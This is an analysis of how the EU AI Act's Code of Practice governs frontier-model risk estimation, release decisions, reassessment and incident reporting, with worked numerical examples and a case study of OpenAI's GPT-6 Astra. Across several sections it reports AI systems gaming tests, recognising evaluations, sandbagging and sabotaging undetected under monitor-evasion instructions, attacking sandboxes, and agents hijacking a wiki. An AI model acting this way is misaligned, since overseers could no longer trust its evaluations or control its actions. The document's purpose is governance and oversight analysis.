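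Assessors choose a set of scenarios, break each into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI assistance. They then pick indicators, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and ask experts to estimate a range for how each factor would change if a model reached a given score. A computer draws a value for each factor from these ranges, combines the values, and repeats this many times. This gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

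The method is meant to work for all four specified risks, but its developers have tested it mainly on cyber offence and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Several examples in the Chapter's open search, such as risks to democratic processes, seem similar to these diffuse harms. A company that adds one of them to its list may have to rely on a much rougher analysis.

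### A worked estimate

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. In an example with invented numbers, a provider assesses a scenario in which criminal groups attack European hospitals with ransomware. Without the new model, 20 groups would each make 30 attempts a year. With it, the attacks would take less work, so 30 groups would each make 40 attempts a year.

To succeed, a group must break in, spread through the network and lock the files before anyone notices. Without the model, the chances of success at these steps are 20, 25 and 40 per cent, each assuming that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 2 per cent. The model raises the chances to 25, 40 and 50 per cent, which gives an overall chance of 5 per cent. This is two and a half times as high, although the chance of success at each step has less than doubled.

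| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 600 | 1,200 |
| Success rate | 2% | 5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 12 | 60 |
| Damage per successful attack | €5 million | €6 million |
| Expected damage per year | €60 million | €360 million |

The model therefore adds €300 million a year in expected damage. The sixfold increase comes from twice as many attempts, a success rate 2.5 times as high and 1.2 times the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues divide up increases like this on a logarithmic scale, which attributes about 51 per cent to the higher success rate, 39 per cent to the extra attempts and 10 per cent to the greater damage. A provider looking for the most useful safeguard would probably start with the model abilities that help attackers succeed.

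A single expected figure hides the uncertainty. Say the experts put the success rate without the model at 1, 2 or 4 per cent, with probabilities of 30, 55 and 15 per cent. Yearly damage would then be €30 million, €60 million or €120 million. With the model, they put the rate at 2, 5 or 10 per cent, with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent, so the damage would be €144 million, €360 million or €720 million. The averages are the same as before, but the provider can now see how likely the worst outcome is. A quantitative matrix, with some rounding for uncertainty, might look like this:

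| Damage per year | Probability without the model | Probability with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Under €100 million | 80–90% | 0–5% |
| €100–500 million | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Over €500 million | 0–5% | 10–20% |

The Chapter also accepts estimates in words. The same findings as a qualitative matrix would be:

| Impact | Probability without the model | Probability with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Likely | Very unlikely |
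| High | Unlikely | Likely |
| Critical | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

The second matrix is easier to read but can hide large changes. If "unlikely" means anything from 5 to 30 per cent, a later model could raise the chance of critical damage from 10 to 25 per cent without changing the matrix. The provider also sets the threshold for "critical" damage. If it raised that threshold from €500 million to €1 billion, no outcome in this example would count as critical.

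In their methodology, Murray and colleagues argue for numerical estimates partly because they are easier to prove wrong. If a company predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely move, reviewers can ask what went wrong. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to check.

The example also shows how a weak test affects the later estimates. Suppose poor elicitation had hidden the model's skill at spreading through networks, and the provider had left the chance of success at that step at 25 per cent. The estimated overall success rate would have been about 3.1 per cent and the expected damage €225 million, more than a third too low.

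Safeguards affect the estimate just as much. If they kept the model away from 80 per cent of attackers, the added damage would fall from €300 million to roughly €60 million. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their own risk models because determined attackers could still get around those on leading AI models.

### How reliable the numbers are

Their cyber study is a useful test of whether anyone can do this well yet. It estimates the risk in nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could reliably complete all the benchmark tasks. The October 2025 AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage) was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

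The estimates are fragile. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the work was demanding, the nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the hospital example, dividing the €360 million estimate by ten would move it from the middle row of the matrix to the top, and multiplying it by ten would move it to the bottom.

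Two scenarios showed a lower risk with AI than without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose estimates often had narrower ranges than the baseline and so excluded the high values that had raised the average. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but they think the results can help set priorities.

This is a problem for companies, because the Chapter requires at least state-of-the-art estimation methods, and one of the most detailed published estimates comes with a warning against using its numbers to make decisions. The Chapter allows qualitative estimates, but they don't remove the uncertainty. An expert who can't tell whether the damage will be €36 million or €3.6 billion has no better grounds for choosing between "moderate" and "critical".

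### When the best test is unreliable

The tests that feed these estimates have problems of their own. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how the evaluators treated these attempts:

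| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. They differ because of a choice about how to score cheating, so running the same tests more times would not remove the differences. The right choice may also depend on the risk. There is good reason to count cheating as failure when testing whether the model can do honest programming work. But for cyber offence, finding hidden code that the model was not supposed to see looks like part of the dangerous ability, and counting it as failure could understate the risk.

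METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Trend forecasts, which are among the sources suggested in Measure 3.1, helped to make up for the failed test.

A second problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an OpenAI training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

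A model might misbehave 5 per cent of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 4.9 per cent of them. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in about 4 per cent, which is still a fair guide. If it recognised 90 per cent, they would see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

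A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it may behave the same way outside tests. The danger of concealment is greatest in tests of propensities, where the model only has to behave well for a while, so estimates of loss-of-control risk are probably the most vulnerable to it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

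*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the Act deliberately uses broad terms like "at least state-of-the-art" so that the rules don't become obsolete as the technology changes. The drawback is that the standard is relative, so a company can use the best test available and still learn very little if that test is poor.

Appendix 3.1 appears to close this gap by requiring companies to ensure that their evaluations are valid. Read literally, this requirement could be impossible to meet for some risks. The glossary's definitions are less strict in places. Internal validity requires results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible", but also free from flaws that could undermine them. A company may be able to demonstrate external validity by documenting how its test differs from the real world.

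The most workable reading is that a company with an unreliable test must say so and widen its estimate accordingly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean reporting all three time horizons and explaining which treatment of cheating suits each risk. Reporting only the 11.3 hours would follow the standard method of a leading evaluator but leave out the main reason to doubt the result.

The AI Office can hardly penalise a company for not using a method that doesn't exist, but it can check whether the testers had four weeks or four days, whether they had access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and whether anyone read the transcripts closely enough to notice any cheating by the model.

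## Deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable

After estimating a risk, a company still has to decide whether to release its model, and Commitment 4 of the Chapter covers that decision. Under Measure 4.1, the company sets acceptance criteria and applies them to the model, and under Measure 4.2, it acts on the result.

### Tiers and other criteria

The main tool is the systemic risk tier, a level of danger that the company defines in advance. A tier for cyber offence might begin at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The Code requires the company to define its tiers by what the model can do, though the company may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

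The second condition rules out a tier such as "dangerously good at hacking", because two testers could disagree about whether a model had reached it. The unreached tier is needed because a model already in the top tier could otherwise become far more dangerous and still be judged the same way under the company's criteria. A company could technically satisfy this condition with a top tier that no model will reach for decades, but the tiers must also be "appropriate", and the company has to justify them.

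A risk that reaches a tier can still be acceptable. For each tier, the company's Framework describes the kind of safeguards a model would need, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can pass when a weaker model with none fails.

Providers can forgo tiers only for risks outside the four specified ones. This exemption could suit intimate images made without consent. Many models can already produce them, so a tier based on image quality would be of little use, and a provider might instead limit the share of requests for such images that get past its filters. Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so a provider must use tiers for it, even though persuasion is harder to measure than hacking.

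At least one existing policy does not meet this rule on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, has tiers for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has no tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI studies as a research topic, or for persuasion, which OpenAI handles through usage rules and investigations. To meet Measure 4.1, OpenAI would have to set those tiers in another document. It may have done so, since *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company has outlined how its safety work fits the Code.

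The company must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk, because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. If each of four independent risks carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9 per cent. Risks can also reinforce each other. OpenAI warns that an autonomous model able to get around sandboxing and monitoring could make every other risk harder for the company to control. The Chapter doesn't explain how to combine tiers for risks as different as hacking and persuasion, so companies will probably have to justify their judgement of the overall risk with a qualitative argument.

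### The safety margin in a worked example

Suppose a provider tests its models on 200 simulated networks and counts how many a model breaks into unaided. It has set these tiers:

| Tier | Networks broken into | Safeguards the provider requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Training to refuse requests for attacks |
| 2 | 20% to under 50% | The same, plus filters and account suspensions |
| 3 | 50% or more | The same, plus access for vetted users only |

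A new model breaks into 84 networks (42 per cent) and has the safeguards for Tier 2. If this result is taken at face value, the risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to include a safety margin when it interprets the score. The margin must cover three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the source of the risk, such as abilities that improve after the test; weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation; and safeguards that people get around or switch off. The provider looks at its record with earlier models, where outside testers got scores 5 points higher, on average, than its own staff did. Better tools then added another 4 points in the six months after release.

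| | Without a margin | With a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 42% | 42% |
| Allowance for poor elicitation | None | 5 points |
| Allowance for later improvement | None | 4 points |
| Score to compare with the tiers | 42% | 51% |
| Safeguards needed | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Safeguards in place | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Result | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Doubts about the safeguards should lower the provider's estimate of how well they work. Suppose Tier 2 requires filters that stop 90 per cent of attack requests, and the new filters stop 95 per cent. If the provider's previous filters lost 8 points within six months as users learned to disguise their requests, it should count on the new ones to stop only 87 per cent. The model would then fall short of even the Tier 2 requirement.

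The Chapter gives no formula for the margin, and the choice of formula can decide the outcome. An engineer might combine the two allowances as independent random errors, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives 6.4 points instead of 9, an adjusted score of 48.4 per cent, and a pass. This method would be a poor choice here because both allowances are average shortfalls in the same direction, so they can't be expected to cancel out, but a provider in a hurry has a reason to prefer it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly define what counts as safe.

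Better testing can shrink the margin. If the provider brought in the outside testers before release and they raised the score only to 43 per cent, the provider might add 1 point for abilities they had missed and 4 points for later improvement. The adjusted score would be 48 per cent, and the model would pass on much better evidence. If the testers raised the score to 47 per cent, the provider would have learned that its first result was far too low.

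A provider can also build in a margin by acting early. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security mitigations before a model reaches the critical capability levels in its framework. In April 2026 it added further thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

### Proceeding, restricting or stopping

Measure 4.2 bars a company from developing, using or selling a model with unacceptable risks. A company that finds its partly trained model too dangerous therefore can't carry on training it as before, even if it postpones the launch.

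If the risks aren't acceptable, the provider must make them acceptable before it proceeds. As necessary, it keeps the model off the market, restricts access through licences or usage rules, or withdraws or recalls a model already in use. It also adds safety or security mitigations and repeats the assessment. In the example above, the provider could offer the model only to vetted security firms, which would meet its own requirements for Tier 3. It should also define a Tier 4, since it would then be treating Tier 3, its highest tier, as reached.

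A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can take down the link but can't retrieve the copies. A provider that plans an open release has good reason to build in a larger safety margin, because it can't correct a mistake later.

The same duties apply when a risk is acceptable today but the company can foresee that it will soon become unacceptable, for example because it knows that next month's update will give the model a dangerous new ability.

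### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

These rules can be hard to apply to a real model, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. OpenAI's policy has two tiers for cyber capabilities. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

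On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet tighter security requirements. This is close to what a safety margin should achieve, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof.

OpenAI had decided by 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of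 a hardened operating system.

A perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, so the result could not have distinguished a model at the edge of Critical from one far beyond it. The expert assessments are stronger evidence, but they cover one browser and one operating system, which hardly count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's policy lets it judge the evidence as a whole, and here it was cautious, but a company could use the same discretion to decide that a worrying model falls just below a tier.

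OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September because it believed its safeguards were sufficient. At first, it allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Measure 4.2 allows this sequence of restriction, mitigation and reassessment, and neither set of rules forbids the release of a model rated Critical.

OpenAI's handling of training is more debatable. Its policy requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused only some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. Smaller training runs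 then continued under stricter controls, and a large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI can reply that the policy required a halt only from the formal rating, and that the safeguards were in place by then. That is a fair reading of the policy, but the model had its abilities before it was rated. The timing of the rating matters less under Measure 4.2, because training could continue in August if the risks from that training were acceptable. That depends largely on the new controls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these included encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and a period of restricted internal use. Whether they were good enough has to be judged from the evidence that OpenAI gives the AI Office.

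A plainer problem is that the April 2025 version of the policy has no cyber tier above Critical, which Astra has reached. A successor would get the same label even if it could attack a hundred critical systems at once. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model became Critical, but it applied the 2025 definition to Astra in September 2026. Unless OpenAI has set a higher tier elsewhere, for instance in a document that only the AI Office sees, its cyber tiers no longer meet Measure 4.1's requirement.

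OpenAI's standard for acceptable risk may also be too lenient for the Code. OpenAI judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimise "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ransomware attacks on hospitals in the earlier example, which cost €360 million a year, would fall far below that threshold but may well have a significant impact on the EU market. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms. To comply with the Code, it would have to show that this work makes the risks of those harms acceptable too.

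### How much the safeguards can bear

The decision to accept Astra's risk depends heavily on safeguards, so the safety margin has to cover the chance that they fail. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, a large improvement on the 59 per cent refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if attempts succeeded independently 8.5 per cent of the time, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker would also have to get past classifiers that look for misuse and teams that look for suspicious accounts, so the justification for release has to rest on all these layers together.

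The other danger is that the model itself acts without permission. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

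Monitoring is supposed to catch what those tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says it saw this mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

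That reply is only partly reassuring. The good results suggest that OpenAI will rarely need the monitors. But if Astra's training failed in some situation and the model began to act against its instructions, the conditions would be much like those in the tests where it evaded the monitors. To set a careful margin, OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the monitors less than their record on a cooperative model suggests.

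Astra's cyber rating is already the highest available, so hidden underperformance matters less there than for the other risks. A model that concealed some of its skill at AI research could be rated below the tier it had reached. OpenAI has a sensible rule for this case, which is to either find a way to bring out the hidden ability or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

### Forecasting the next tier

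Companies can prepare safeguards in time only if they know roughly when they will need them. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must estimate in its Framework, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers.

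The gap between tiers can be short. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra as Critical about seven months later. Suppose that a provider in the same position needed eight months to build the next safeguards. In February, it estimated a 25 per cent chance of reaching the next tier by September and a 60 per cent chance by the following February. Its single best guess would fall in the winter, which would suggest that it had time to spare. The 25 per cent estimate is more useful, because a one in four chance that the model arrives before its safeguards is a reason to start work at once.

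According to CADE, the Signatory Taskforce discussed forecasts of this kind in March 2026. After releasing a model, Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for such forecasts, for instance by watching what users manage to do with the model.

A wrong forecast is probably not a breach in itself, since Samwald and colleagues expect the AI Office to treat information about future developments as subject to change. But a forecast can make the duties in Measure 4.2 apply sooner, because they also cover risks that will foreseeably soon be unacceptable. A company that has told the AI Office it expects to cross a tier within three months can't easily claim that it didn't foresee doing so. A company whose model is already in its top tier has no higher tier to forecast, which is another reason for OpenAI to define a tier above Critical.

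### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without comparable ones. Such a provision is usually called a marginal-risk clause because it is based on how much risk the company's model would add to the risk that already exists.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

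To see the argument for these clauses, suppose criminals already use a rival's unprotected model to cause €200 million of damage a year. A provider's own model would add €10 million with full safeguards. With looser safeguards, it would have added €100 million if the rival's model didn't exist, but it now adds only €20 million because most criminals already have what they need. Strict filters also block honest users, including defenders, who need good tools most when attackers already have them. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

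But if ten providers reason in this way, each adds only €10 million and together they add €100 million, without any of them making a decision that looked important. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because every company could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most reckless one and still keep the promise.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. A company might argue that no exception is needed, because harm that would happen anyway does not "stem from" its model, so a rival's release lowers the estimate of the added risk. This argument has some merit, since any estimate of what a model adds needs a baseline, and the Chapter suggests collecting market analyses of other models. But taken to its conclusion, it would make almost any model acceptable once another company had released a dangerous enough one. It also fits poorly with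 the Chapter's provision for comparing models, which compares them with a safe model.

The AI Office has taken a middle position. At the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026, it said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German publication Digital Magazin adds that the AI Office wants strict evidence and procedures but has not yet presented a final method for judging them.

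So the AI Office doesn't treat the clauses as incompatible with the Code. Its position fits best with Measure 4.2 if a company may count a rival's release as evidence about the risk, but must still find the resulting risk acceptable under criteria it has justified in advance. OpenAI could probably apply its clause within those limits, but would exceed them if it relied on the clause to release a model that failed its criteria.

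### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in February 2026, when it revised its scaling policy to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors. There is a serious case for such a rule. If a careful company stops while equally advanced rivals carry on, the dangerous technology arrives at about the same time and the careful company has less influence over it. A company that is a year ahead can stop for six months and lose much less.

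In many situations, such a rule would not conflict with Measure 4.2. If the risks are acceptable, the company does not need to pause, and if new safeguards can make them acceptable, it can add them and proceed. The two conflict when no available safeguard is enough and competitors are close behind. A company that followed the rule could then keep going, whereas Measure 4.2 would require it to stop.

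Keeping the model out of Europe might not solve the problem, because Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale. The company has to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable. Arguing that the world is safer with a careful company leading AI development would not be enough, even if true, because that argument concerns the company's influence over the industry.

A signatory could still hold such a policy without breaching the Code if it followed stricter criteria for the models the Code covers. It would have much more trouble using its competitive position as one of those criteria, because a model's ability to help criminals shut down hospitals doesn't depend on how far behind the signatory's rivals are.

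## When assessments must be done and redone

A company's decision that a risk is acceptable can go out of date within weeks, because the model, its users and the methods for testing it all change. The Chapter therefore requires light tests throughout the model's life, a full assessment before release and after significant changes, and a review of the Framework at least once a year.

Under Measure 1.2, the company chooses the "trigger points" at which it will run the light tests and justifies them in its Framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a new tool, or wider access, such as when the first hundred employees start using the model. These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so a set of automated questions that runs overnight can be enough. If a test shows an unexpected jump in the model's hacking skill, the company may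 have to test more thoroughly or bring forward the full assessment. The Chapter sets no minimum number of trigger points, but a company that tested only at the start and end of training would learn of such a jump only at the end.

A full assessment covers every step from identifying risks to mitigating them. The company must complete one before releasing a model and repeat it whenever something materially undermines its case for release. For its most capable models, it must usually also repeat the assessment every six months.

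Each year, the company reviews the Framework itself, checking whether its processes suit the way it expects to develop, sell and use models over the next 12 months. It also records each time it failed to follow the Framework, and why. A serious incident or a big change in how it trains models can lead to an earlier review.

### A calendar for one model

A company that has never trained a model in this class might settle its plans on 11 January 2027 for a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the Act's threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate their compute before the run starts. The two-week notification period would therefore begin on 11 January, months before training passes the threshold.

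| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the company notified on 25 January |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 22 February |
| 19 April | Training passes 10^25 operations, a trigger point the company chose: light tests |
| 28 June | Pre-training ends, another trigger point: light tests |
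| 26 July to 3 September | Full assessment |
| 7 September | Release; Model Report or interim report due |
| 28 September | Last day for the full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one |
| 7 March 2028 | Updated Model Report due, if the first arrived on release day |
| 7 September 2028 | Last day for the yearly Framework review |

Confirming the Framework means getting the company's internal approvals. The company must do this within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release, which here would be 24 August. The second deadline only matters if release comes less than six weeks after notification. That could happen if extra training pushed a nearly finished model over the threshold.

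A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval and submit the Model Report the same day. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the report up to 15 business days after release. Until then, the AI Office has an interim report that gives the company's reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the test results behind those reasons.

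The update due in March 2028 must report on a full assessment, so the work has to start well before then. The company can skip the update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- For every identified risk, the model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model.

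The first exception is of little use to a company that keeps adding tools to its model. The second could leave a long gap between updates. If the company skips the March update because it expects to release a successor on 28 March, and the launch slips to June, the older model will have gone nine months without an update. The Chapter doesn't cover such delays, but the missing update is presumably due as soon as the company knows the successor will be late.

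### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Companies often improve a model and release it under a new name, but the European Commission may still consider it the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it chose this rule for legal certainty, because it is hard to say how much change makes a model new.

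Under the rule, a version released today may still have until August 2027 to comply if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before August 2025. Only a successor from a new run clearly falls outside this grace period. Outsiders may be unable to tell which case applies because, as the Commission notes, the answer can depend on non-public details of the training.

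A company may have to reassess a model even if it is legally the same one, because Measure 7.6 depends on whether the case for release still holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or new kinds of use can all undermine that case. So can better testing methods, if they suggest that the earlier results were wrong.

Providers can use the safety margin to judge whether a change is material. In the earlier hacking example, better testing left the model with an adjusted score of 48 per cent, including 4 points for later improvement, just below the start of Tier 3 at 50 per cent. If a new tool then raised the model's score by 6 points, it would exceed the 4-point allowance, and the case for release would no longer hold. Six updates that each added 1 point would have the same effect. The provider should therefore compare each update with the last fully assessed version,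 because each change would look small compared with the version just before it.

If a company deliberately makes a change that undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, it must finish the new assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. If something external undermines the case, such as a new way to bypass the model's filters, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both. Measure 4.2 still applies during that time, so the company can't keep selling a model whose risks it already knows are unacceptable.

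Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the calendar, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A company above the threshold must notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks itself.

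Compute is a poor measure of how much some of these changes affect risk. A short round of extra training can remove a model's refusals and make it much more dangerous, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission calls its threshold "indicative", so it could still treat whoever did this as a provider. In practice, the original provider has to plan for such attacks, since Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust to them.

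### Watching the model after release

The company has to monitor the model in use to know whether its case for release still holds. Measure 3.5 calls this post-market monitoring. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. A company that builds its model into its own chatbot must monitor the model there too.

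Monitoring is much harder if people can download the model and run it on their own computers. The company then has no logs to analyse, and must rely on signs such as discussions on public forums or malware that contains the model's code.

At the Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented such monitoring as a complement to pre-release tests, according to CADE Project. Measure 3.5 had required monitoring since the Code came out a year earlier, so Digital Magazin overstates the change when it describes a shift from a one-off snapshot to continuous observation. Still, the discussion makes it harder for a signatory to argue that passing pre-release tests is enough. For example, a provider may be able to detect a manipulation campaign spread over many accounts only by looking at patterns across them.

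The company must also let outsiders study the model after release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can't take legal action against those who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data.

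The company also cannot normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information, would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the agreement governed access under Measure 3.5.

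### Serious incidents and near misses

Under Commitment 9, the company must track, investigate and report serious incidents. The Commission says that these include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, as well as any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report according to the result:

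| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after that.

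More than one reporting deadline can apply to the same event. If criminals use a model to lock a hospital's files and the hospital restores them within a week, the disruption may not be "irreversible", and the company would have five days to report the attack as a cybersecurity breach. If the hospital can never recover its systems, the company has two days. The company may not know by the second day whether the systems can be recovered, so it would be safer to report by then.

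A near miss is a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company doesn't have to report near misses as they occur, but a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report or review the Framework.

One case shows how blurred the boundary is. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki to leave results and links for one another between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

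OpenAI filed an incident report on the takeover of a German wiki, but it was unclear which deadline applied because nobody had shown any measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover could count as a serious cybersecurity breach because of its scale and the attempted attacks, or as a near miss because the site was dormant and the agents stole nothing. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

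In another case, by contrast, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025, but a template doesn't help a company decide whether it must report an incident.

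### Using a model before releasing it

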